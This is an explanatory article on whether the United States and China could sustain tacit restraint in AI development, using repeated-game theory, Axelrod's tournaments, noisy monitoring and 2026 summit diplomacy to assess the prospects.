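# Repeated-game cooperation between rival powers and the winner-take-all problem for AI

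## What is tacit restraint between AI rivals?

Tacit restraint means holding back in the expectation that a rival will too, without an enforceable agreement. Two gas stations on the same corner practice it when neither starts a price war because each knows the other would quickly match any cut. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars of international relations use it to explain why hostile states sometimes leave each other alone even though no authority above them can punish either one. Rivals may discuss their restraint openly and even announce it, but it is still tacit if each side keeps to it only because of how it expects the other to respond.

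The main rivals in AI are the United States and China. Each wants more capable systems than the other has, but each also has some reason to fear that a hurried race could lead to a war or an accident with a poorly controlled system. No treaty requires them to slow down, and no court could enforce one against either government. So it matters a good deal whether they could hold back without an enforceable agreement.

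### Two games

The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners questioned separately. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The game has four payoffs: T for defecting alone (the temptation), R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. With the usual values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the outcomes are as follows, with A's payoff first in each cell.

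| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, because a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to defection would rise from 3 to 5.

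Trust does not solve the dilemma. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate gains 2 points by defecting, compared with 1 point if the other is certain to defect. A promise doesn't help either if breaking it leaves the payoffs unchanged. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 points a round, which is less than both players would get by cooperating every time.

The stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that each player does best by cooperating if the others do. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Swapping the two highest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual cooperation yields R = 5 and defecting against a cooperator yields T = 3, turns it into a stag hunt.

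| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B's choice, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating yields 5p on average and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better when p exceeds one third. Other payoffs would change that threshold, but in any stag hunt, unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the better choice if A is confident enough that B will cooperate.

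Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt is less obvious than people often assume. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du call it a prisoner's dilemma in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They argue that a laboratory may lose its edge if it slows while its competitors continue, and that governments face the same problem. In their account, Washington fears that slowing would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that slowing would leave it further behind. But these are both fears of cooperating alone, which is the worst outcome for a player in a stag hunt too. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each government would also rather race alone than have both stop.

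A government that thought unrestrained development might end in disaster for itself could well prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, including a lead over its rival. American officials talk as though they value a lead for its own sake, but they are talking about a race in which China is competing. Their statements are weak evidence of what they would want if China had verifiably stopped.

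### What the moves mean for AI

In AI, "cooperate" and "defect" could stand for several quite different things. The most common include training, the long computation that produces a model; deployment, which means putting the finished model to use; and automated self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

| Activity | Holding back | Defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
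| Training | Slow the largest training runs or cap their size | Train at full speed, or exceed the cap in secret |
| Deployment | Keep a new model out of use until testers have finished with it | Release it, or hand it to the military, at once |
| Automated self-improvement | Keep people in charge of AI research | Let AI systems design and train the next generation |
| Sabotage | Leave the rival's data centers, models and staff alone | Hack, steal from or damage them |

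These forms of restraint differ in how much a state gives up. A government that delays deployment still has the model and may privately be as capable as a rival that released one. A government that slows a training run gives up the capability itself, at least for a while. Restraint on self-improvement could require the greatest sacrifice and be the most dangerous to break if AI systems can speed up AI research, because a small lead might then widen quickly.

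Sabotage differs from the rest because it affects the rival's program, not the saboteur's own. A state might refrain from sabotage unconditionally, or it might reserve sabotage to punish a rival that breaks a limit on training or self-improvement. In the second case, an attack listed as defection in the table would be a punishment.

The two-by-two table also leaves out that slowing down is a matter of degree and that each "player" is a government plus several competing companies. Restraint also requires both sides to have the same understanding of what it covers. If Washington thinks it covers training runs above some size and Beijing thinks it covers only military systems, each can honor its own version and still appear to the other to be cheating.

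### A win that would end the game

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason to cooperate if they play only once, but they may have one if they expect to meet again. In the first table, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points in that round. If the other side then defects in every later round, both get 1 point per round instead of 3, so the original defector loses 2 points each time. A player who expects enough later rounds, and cares about them, therefore does better by cooperating.

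AI may be unusual because it could give one rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on the others and keep doing so. Even a large lead is decisive only if the loser can never respond. A state that breaks its rival's codes for a year can do great harm, but the rival changes its codes and remembers what happened, and the repeated game continues.

Cooperation depends on the prospect of future rounds, and a final win would end them. If a government believes that a burst of unrestrained AI development could bring such a win, the threat of retaliation deters it much less, because it expects its rival to be unable to retaliate. The rival can reason the same way. Even a state that doesn't want to dominate anyone has to consider that if it holds back, its rival might win permanently.

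Analysts disagree about whether any lead in AI would be that large or last that long, but restraint can fail before anyone settles the question. Leaders who believe a final victory is possible would fear retaliation less, whether or not they are right.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to slow development, though some heads of AI companies have called for it. No meeting between the two presidents has produced a limit on training, deployment or automated self-improvement, or a promise not to sabotage the other country's AI projects.

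Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The dialogue took shape at the September summit in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and both sides adopted it, so the talks are not necessarily limited to systems more capable than people. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to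 CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House did not define what counts as an incident for the channel, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. By mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

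Even a well-run channel would be a modest kind of cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such information could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. That is valuable in a stag hunt, where doubt about the rival is the obstacle, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to race. Zhang and Du also point out that sending an alert about a failure may expose weaknesses to attackers.

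The two presidents differ in public about going further. Before the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took this as a sign that he would keep opposing guardrails (*‘Under human control’*, 2026). Xi said at the summit that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but wrote in a post that Stan quoted that it must not "drift toward global governance". Xi sounds more open to limits, but he has less to lose by saying so if China is behind, and in his public remarks at the two autumn summits he named no specific limit that China would accept.

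The November meeting in Shenzhen came closest to mutual restraint. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is more general. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, says Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention the military pledge. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than both accounts, but neither contains the phrase "minimum guardrails,"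 and it is weak evidence of a broader deal. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

If both armies keep to the understanding, it would limit how they use AI but not what they develop. It may not depend on reciprocity. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and commanders may want a person to approve a major strike whatever the other side does. In that case, neither state is giving anything up in return for the other's restraint. That would change if removing the human made a force faster in battle, and the lack of a definition of a "major" action would then matter.

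The United States is trying to slow China's AI development without slowing its own. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. He also said China had ordered few of the chips it may still buy under license because it is trying to build its own supply. Neither country's policy includes an offer to slow down if the other does.

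The two countries do meet regularly. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that both sides may want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, rather than AI and chip controls. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, with tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce still to settle.

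## How can repetition sustain cooperation without enforcement?

The threat of losing future cooperation deters a player from cheating only if that player cares enough about later rounds. Game theorists measure how much a player cares with the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It reflects both the preference for a benefit now over the same benefit later and the chance that the next round never happens. A government that values a guaranteed payoff next year at 90 percent of the same payoff now, and sees a 10 percent chance that the relationship ends before then, has a yearly δ of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

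A payoff two rounds away has a weight of δ², one three rounds away has δ³, and so on. One point per round forever is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 that is 10 points, so mutual cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 30. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) called the influence of later rounds on present choices "the shadow of the future".

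### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose the rival uses grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other side defects once and then defecting forever. A player who always cooperates with this rival gets R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T now and P in every later round, since the best reply to permanent defection is to defect too. That comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

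R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one, so losing 2 points in each later round cancels the 2 points gained by defecting now. Postponing the defection doesn't help, because the player faces the same choice in each round until somebody defects.

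Tit-for-tat is milder. A player using it cooperates first and then copies the rival's last move. Someone who always defects against it gets T once and P ever after, exactly as against grim trigger, so δ must again be at least 0.5. But there is a cheaper way to cheat. The cheater can defect, cooperate in the next round while the rival retaliates, and then defect again once the rival has gone back to cooperating. The payoffs run T, S, T, S and so on, which is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). This is no better than steady cooperation when

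δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. Axelrod proved that these are the only two ways of cheating that matter. A tit-for-tat player reacts only to the last move, so if some way of cheating pays, then either constant defection or strict alternation pays. Tit-for-tat therefore deters cheating when δ is at least as large as both fractions.

The totals below show what a player earns against a rival using tit-for-tat.

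| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

At δ = 0.6, grim trigger would deter a cheater but tit-for-tat would not. Under grim trigger, the rival never cooperates again after being cheated, while under tit-for-tat the cheater can restore cooperation by accepting S instead of R for one round.

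Tit-for-tat, the milder threat, is also the first to fail as the temptation T grows. If T rises from 5 to 5.9, the threshold δ for grim trigger rises only from 0.5 to 0.59, but the threshold for tit-for-tat rises from 0.67 to 0.97. At T = 6, tit-for-tat cannot deter anyone whose δ is below 1. Grim trigger could still work at T = 50, with a δ of about 0.96. (By then the players would do better taking turns exploiting each other than cooperating steadily, so the game is no longer a textbook prisoner's dilemma.) A larger prize for cheating therefore requires a more patient rival, a harsher punishment or both. These figures all assume that the victim can still punish.

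The discount factor can also drop suddenly. Axelrod describes a manufacturer on the edge of bankruptcy whose best customers begin refusing to pay, claiming that the goods are defective. They had paid before because they expected to do business with the firm again. A state that expected its rival to drop out of contention would similarly have less reason to cooperate.

### Axelrod's tournaments

A government rarely knows which strategy its rival is using, and no strategy is best against every other. The best reply to a rival who never cooperates is always to defect, but if δ is high enough, the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect. Axelrod held two computer tournaments to look for a strategy that would do well against many others.

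For Axelrod's first tournament, academics from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology submitted fourteen programs, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Every program played every other, and a copy of itself, for 200 rounds with the standard payoffs. He ran the contest five times to get more stable scores. Constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 points in a match, and constant mutual defection 200. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which averaged 504 points.

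The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that were never the first to defect, or at least not until the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the rest averaged 401. Joss is an example of what went wrong for the others. It played tit-for-tat but defected without provocation about one time in ten. In a match against tit-for-tat, its first such defection started a chain of alternating retaliation, and its second turned that into permanent mutual defection. Joss won the match by 241 points to 236, but two programs that cooperated throughout would have scored 600 each.

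Grim trigger also competed in the tournament, under the name Friedman, and finished near the bottom of the nice programs. It is the better deterrent against a rival who knows about it and calculates correctly. But many of the programs in the tournament defected to test their opponents and were ready to return to cooperation if punished, and grim trigger never cooperated again after a defection.

The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, and the entrants ranged from professors to a ten-year-old hobbyist. All the entrants had Axelrod's analysis of the first tournament. To stop programs from exploiting a known last round, he announced that each move had a 0.346 percent chance of ending the match, and drew five match lengths, from 63 to 308 moves. Anyone could have entered tit-for-tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. Nice programs took fourteen of the top fifteen places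 and only one of the bottom fifteen.

But niceness alone was not enough. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because other programs defected every other move against opponents that overlooked isolated defections.

Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four properties combined. It was nice, it retaliated promptly, it forgave by returning to cooperation after a single punishment, and it was clear enough for the other side to see that cooperation was the best reply. He also simulated later tournaments in which successful programs became more common. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread at first but died out once the weak programs it exploited had disappeared. Tit-for-tat still led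 after a thousand generations.

The tournaments are better evidence about some of these properties than about the strategy as a whole. Their games also had only a 0.346 percent chance of ending after each move. That puts δ at 0.99654, far above the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs, so the tournaments provide little evidence about rivals close to that threshold.

### Objections to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat never beats its opponent. A player using it never defects more often than the other side, so it can tie a match or lose narrowly but cannot win. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, counted matches won in the first tournament instead of points, and tit-for-tat came last. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered the program.)

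Axelrod had made the same observation and didn't regard it as a defect. The aim was to score points, and tit-for-tat did so by getting its opponents to cooperate. That is a fair answer for a state that cares about its own security and wealth. If a state cares only about being ahead, one side's gain is the other's loss, and Axelrod accepted that constant defection is then the dominant strategy, however much future rounds matter. Repetition therefore can't produce restraint between two governments that both see AI purely as a contest to be ahead.

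Tit-for-tat's victories also depended on the tournament format and on which programs entered. Rapoport and his colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to simulate a different competition, in which three groups of five programs each sent a winner to a final, and tried all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11 percent of these contests, and the program that had originally come second won 30 percent. But the eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent, so the change of format weakened the case for tit-for-tat much more than the case for not defecting first.

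The original code for the second tournament's entries still exists. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got it working again and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate version of tit-for-tat that could break out of cycles of retaliation, won most of the rest. After adding newer strategies, the researchers concluded that the original field had been especially favorable to tit-for-tat. In a much larger field of 176 strategies, tit-for-tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions, according to *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

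A more theoretical objection is that tit-for-tat may be displaced even after everyone has adopted it. Axelrod showed that if δ is high enough, a lone newcomer among tit-for-tat players cannot do better than they do. But the newcomer can do equally well, which makes displacement possible. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, can be permanently safe from displacement.

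In a population of tit-for-tat players with a few who play tit-for-two-tats, everyone cooperates, so nobody can tell the two strategies apart. If some players then join who defect on their first move and play tit-for-tat afterward, a tit-for-tat player falls into endless alternating retaliation with them and gets 23.7 points at δ = 0.9. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the first defection, keeps cooperating and gets 27. Tit-for-two-tats therefore spreads, and a population that plays it is easy to exploit.

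The result concerns a breeding population, so it doesn't show that restraint between two governments would decay, but something similar could happen. Axelrod suggested that where nearly everyone is nice, players may do better to give up the ability to recognize and punish defectors if maintaining it takes a lot of resources. After enough years without a defection, a state might cut back its monitoring, and the restraint would then depend on a threat that the state could no longer carry out.

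### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

Even a state that can punish may not want to. The usual test of whether a threat is credible is subgame perfection, which requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the other's after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if both followed the plan. This rules out threats that a state would be foolish to carry out.

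Tit-for-tat generally fails the test of subgame perfection. Suppose A defects once and both sides otherwise follow tit-for-tat. B is supposed to retaliate in the next round, while A, copying B's last move, cooperates. They then swap roles every round, forever. B's payoffs from retaliating are therefore T, S, T, S and so on, the same sequence an alternating cheater gets. If B ignores the defection instead, both go back to cooperating and B gets R in every round. At δ = 0.9, B gets 26.3 points from retaliating and 30 from ignoring the defection.

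Tit-for-tat deters alternation only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), but retaliating is worthwhile only if δ is no higher than that fraction. Both conditions therefore hold only when δ equals the fraction, which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. In real life, B might retaliate anyway, to avoid teaching A that it can defect without being punished. That is a sensible reason, but it assumes that A is not simply following tit-for-tat.

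The same weakness matters for the evolutionary objection. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if players sometimes err, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable after all, as long as it is the best response to itself after every sequence of moves, which tit-for-tat is not.

Grim trigger is subgame perfect because once both sides expect permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. But both would gain by agreeing to cooperate again. At δ = 0.9, permanent mutual defection is worth 10 points to each side and a fresh start is worth 30. A cheater who expects to negotiate a fresh start therefore has little to fear from a threat of permanent defection. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, pointed out that if players can talk after a defection, they may not carry out a punishment that also hurts the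 punisher, and showed that in many games this strictly limits how much cooperation is possible.

The punishment need not be permanent, though. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) used punishments of fixed length. After a defection, both players punish each other for a set number of rounds and then resume cooperation. If either player departs from the punishment, it starts again. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two rounds of mutual defection deter cheating when δ is at least 0.62, and three rounds when it is at least 0.54. These thresholds are close to grim trigger's 0.5, and the threat is far less drastic. But both sides have to agree on what counts as a defection and when the punishment is over.

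Another possibility is to make punishing profitable for the victim. The cheater cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. The victim gets T in that round, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. With the standard payoffs, this works when δ is at least 2/3. Between AI rivals, it might mean that a state which had exceeded a limit on training paused while the other caught up. The cheater has to accept the penalty voluntarily, which it would do only if it believed the other side would stop punishing it afterward.

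### The folk theorem

Repetition can sustain many arrangements besides grim trigger and fixed punishments. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

To state this exactly, let gᵢ be player i's payoff in a round. The player's minimax payoff, mᵢ, is the lowest that the rival can hold it to when it makes its best reply:

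mᵢ = min (over the rival's strategies) of max (over i's strategies) of gᵢ.

In the prisoner's dilemma this is P, because a rival who always defects can hold a player to 1 point but no lower. The average payoff over the whole game is

(1 − δ)(gᵢ(1) + δgᵢ(2) + δ²gᵢ(3) + …),

where gᵢ(1) is the payoff in the first round, and so on. The factor 1 − δ turns the total back into points per round. Now take any pair of average payoffs (v₁, v₂) that the players could reach by mixing the outcomes in the payoff table, with v₁ > m₁ and v₂ > m₂. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that there is some level of δ below 1 above which a subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those averages.

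Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, had reached a narrower result with a simpler threat. If anyone deviates, his players return forever to the equilibrium of the single-round game, so the theorem covers only outcomes that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma the two versions coincide, since the single-round equilibrium also yields P. They differ when a rival can threaten something worse than ordinary competition, such as a state that can sabotage data centers rather than just race. Fudenberg and Maskin's version covers such threats, but only if the punisher would carry them out. With three or more players, it also needs a condition ensuring that the group can reward those who punish.

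The theorem proves that cooperation is possible without enforcement, but its weakness is that it also permits many other outcomes. At δ = 0.9 and the standard payoffs, both sides can cooperate forever, with grim trigger as the threat. In another equilibrium, A defects every second round while B always cooperates, and A averages about 4 points to B's 1.5. B keeps cooperating because defecting would trigger permanent mutual defection, which is worse for B. Permanent mutual defection from the first round is also an equilibrium, at any δ, because neither side gains by cooperating with a rival who always defects.

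So a high δ does not predict restraint. Washington and Beijing could both be patient, face payoffs that make cooperation sustainable, and still race because each expects the other to. Experiments are needed to find out which equilibrium people reach, because the theorem doesn't determine it.

Axelrod offered a way out of permanent defection. A small group of tit-for-tat players can thrive in a population of constant defectors if they meet each other often enough. At δ = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player gets 30 points from playing another and 9 from playing a constant defector, while defectors get 10 from playing each other. The tit-for-tat players therefore come out ahead if more than 1 in 21 of their encounters (about 5 percent) are with each other.

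Two rival powers have no such group to join, but the same arithmetic applies if the 5 percent is a belief about the rival. Consider a government stuck in mutual defection that expects its rival either to play tit-for-tat as well or to defect constantly. It would gain on average by trying tit-for-tat if it put the chance of the first above 5 percent. The threshold is low because a failed attempt loses only one point. If the government lost far more by cooperating alone for one round, with S at −50 instead of 0, it would need to be about 72 percent confident.

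## What if a rival's actions are seen late or wrongly?

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger deter cheating only if each side can tell what the other did. Game theorists use the word "noise" for two kinds of error. A player may make a move it didn't intend, as when a company breaks a limit that its government meant to keep. Or a rival may misread a move that the player did intend.

### One misread move

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated for two rounds. In round 3 they cooperate again, but B mistakes A's move for a defection.

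| Round | A's move | B's move | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | B misreads A's move |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | B retaliates for the defection it thinks it saw |
| 5 | Defect | Cooperate | A retaliates for round 4, while B copies A's cooperation |
| 6 | Cooperate | Defect | B retaliates for round 5, while A copies B's cooperation |
| 7 | Defect | Cooperate | As in round 5 |

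Both have followed the rule, and each believes the other defected first. They now average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, and only another mistake can end the cycle. If B overlooks one of A's defections, cooperation returns. If A mistakes one of B's cooperative moves for a defection, both sides defect from then on.

If both players misread moves at the same rate, then over a long enough game they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. Their average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points, the same as if they chose every move by coin toss. Making errors rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because feuds start less often but last longer, since only another error ends them.

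### Ways to stop the feud

The simplest fix is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the rival cooperates, but retaliates against only some defections. Too much forgiveness would invite cheating. A very patient player who defects once gains T − R, or 2 points. If the rival retaliates while the cheater goes back to cooperating, the cheater loses R − S, or 3 points. When the rival forgives with probability q, the expected loss is 3(1 − q), which is at least as large as the gain if q is at most one third.

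*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) also uses a forgiveness rate of one in three. At that rate, a misread move leads to two retaliations on average before somebody forgives. Less patient players must forgive less often to deter cheating. At δ = 0.9 they can forgive at most about one defection in four, and at δ = 2/3, where tit-for-tat itself only just deters cheating, they can forgive none.

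In contrite tit-for-tat, each player keeps track of whether it and its rival are in good standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. It defects only when it is in good standing and its rival is not. If A defects by accident, B retaliates in the next round and keeps its good standing, while A cooperates and accepts the punishment. Both cooperate in the round after that. But this works only if the offender knows it defected. If B misreads A's move, A treats B's retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, and the two fall into the same cycle of retaliation as ordinary tit-for-tat players.

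A third strategy, win-stay lose-shift, which Boerlijst and his colleagues call Pavlov, cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After an accidental defection, the moves differ, so both players defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both cooperate again. The strategy also recovers from a misread move, though it takes a round longer. Its weakness is that it punishes cheating only mildly. A cheater gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round. With the standard payoffs, both amounts are 2 points, so any player with a δ below 1 would rather cheat.

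The better repair depends partly on the rival. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had. The noise in their study consisted of mistaken moves, which favors contrition. A government could be contrite if it discovered that one of its own laboratories broke a limit, but it has nothing to be contrite about when its rival wrongly accuses it. Generosity by the accuser is therefore more useful where the main danger is bad intelligence.

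### Punishing when nobody cheated

If a state excuses every doubtful signal, its rival can cheat and claim the signal was wrong. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a group can keep cooperating when its members can't observe each other's conduct directly. Their players are firms that hold back output to keep the price of a product high. A firm can't see how much the others produce. It sees only the market price, which may fall because another firm overproduced or because demand was weak. The firms therefore set a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

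If the firms have chosen the trigger and the length of the punishment well, no firm ever overproduces, because the extra profit is not worth the added risk of a price war. Every firm can work this out, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand is the cause. They punish each other anyway, because if they let the low price pass, overproducing would carry no risk and they would stop limiting their output.

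Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any week of normal cooperation, which sets off a ten-week price war. The firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average and then fight for ten, so they spend a fifth of their time punishing each other even though none of them has cheated. The example is plausible because its figures are close to Porter's estimates for American railroads in the 1880s.

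The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are standard, δ = 0.9, and any alarm leads to permanent mutual defection. If false alarms occur in 5 percent of the rounds in which both sides cooperate, they cut the value of cooperating from 30 points to about 24. The threat of permanent defection still deters cheating if a defection raises the chance of an alarm to at least about 21 percent. An alarm that misses most defections can therefore still deter cheating, but no punishment will do so if the alarm is just as likely when nobody cheats.

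Two of Green and Porter's assumptions fit rival powers badly. In their model, all firms see the same price, so they start and stop punishing together. But intelligence about a foreign AI program is usually secret. If Washington retaliated on a tip from an informant unknown to Beijing, Beijing would see an unprovoked defection. Green and Porter also thought their scheme was complicated enough that firms would probably have to agree on it explicitly. Rivals relying on tacit restraint would have no such agreement, although a channel for AI incidents could help by making one side's private suspicions known to both.

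### How people handle noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people respond to noise. They had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. To create noise, a computer reversed one intended move in eight in most sessions. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. The cooperation rates below come from the last four games of each session.

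| Benefit to the other player | Error rate | Moves that were cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1/8 | 32% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 49% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82% |
| 8 | None | 78% |

With a benefit of 3, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and it also earned the most. With the larger benefits, cooperation can be an equilibrium, and people cooperated much more. An error rate of 1/16 did no detectable harm, but a rate of 1/8 did.

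The players coped with the noise by being slow to retaliate. In the three treatments with an error rate of 1/8 and a benefit of at least 4, they went on cooperating 63 to 67 percent of the time after a partner's first defection. Without errors the figure was 42 percent. In each of those three treatments, the most profitable strategy anyone used was to wait for two bad rounds in a row before punishing. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used win-stay lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium. The study's main result has held up. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* and records it as successful.

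Other players can exploit this kind of patience. In all three treatments, a player could have earned slightly more by defecting in the first round and playing a lenient strategy afterward. Nobody did, but these were volunteers in a 90-minute session, and a government with a staff of analysts would be more likely to notice the opportunity. The volunteers also knew the exact error rate, whereas no government knows exactly how often its own intelligence is wrong.

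Players in the laboratory lost little by waiting for a second defection, because the first took only a few points from them and they could retaliate just as well a round later. If a rival has a secret AI program, waiting may lead to a larger loss or leave the victim less able to retaliate.

### When the news comes late

Even in the ordinary game, delay makes cheating more attractive. If a rival using grim trigger needs k rounds to discover a defection, the cheater collects T in each of them. The condition for deterrence changes from δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) to

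δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs and monthly rounds, the minimum δ for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.94 if discovery takes a year. Sufficiently patient players can tolerate any delay, as long as the punishment is just as severe when it comes. But a country that advances in secret may be too far ahead by then for its rival to do anything about it.

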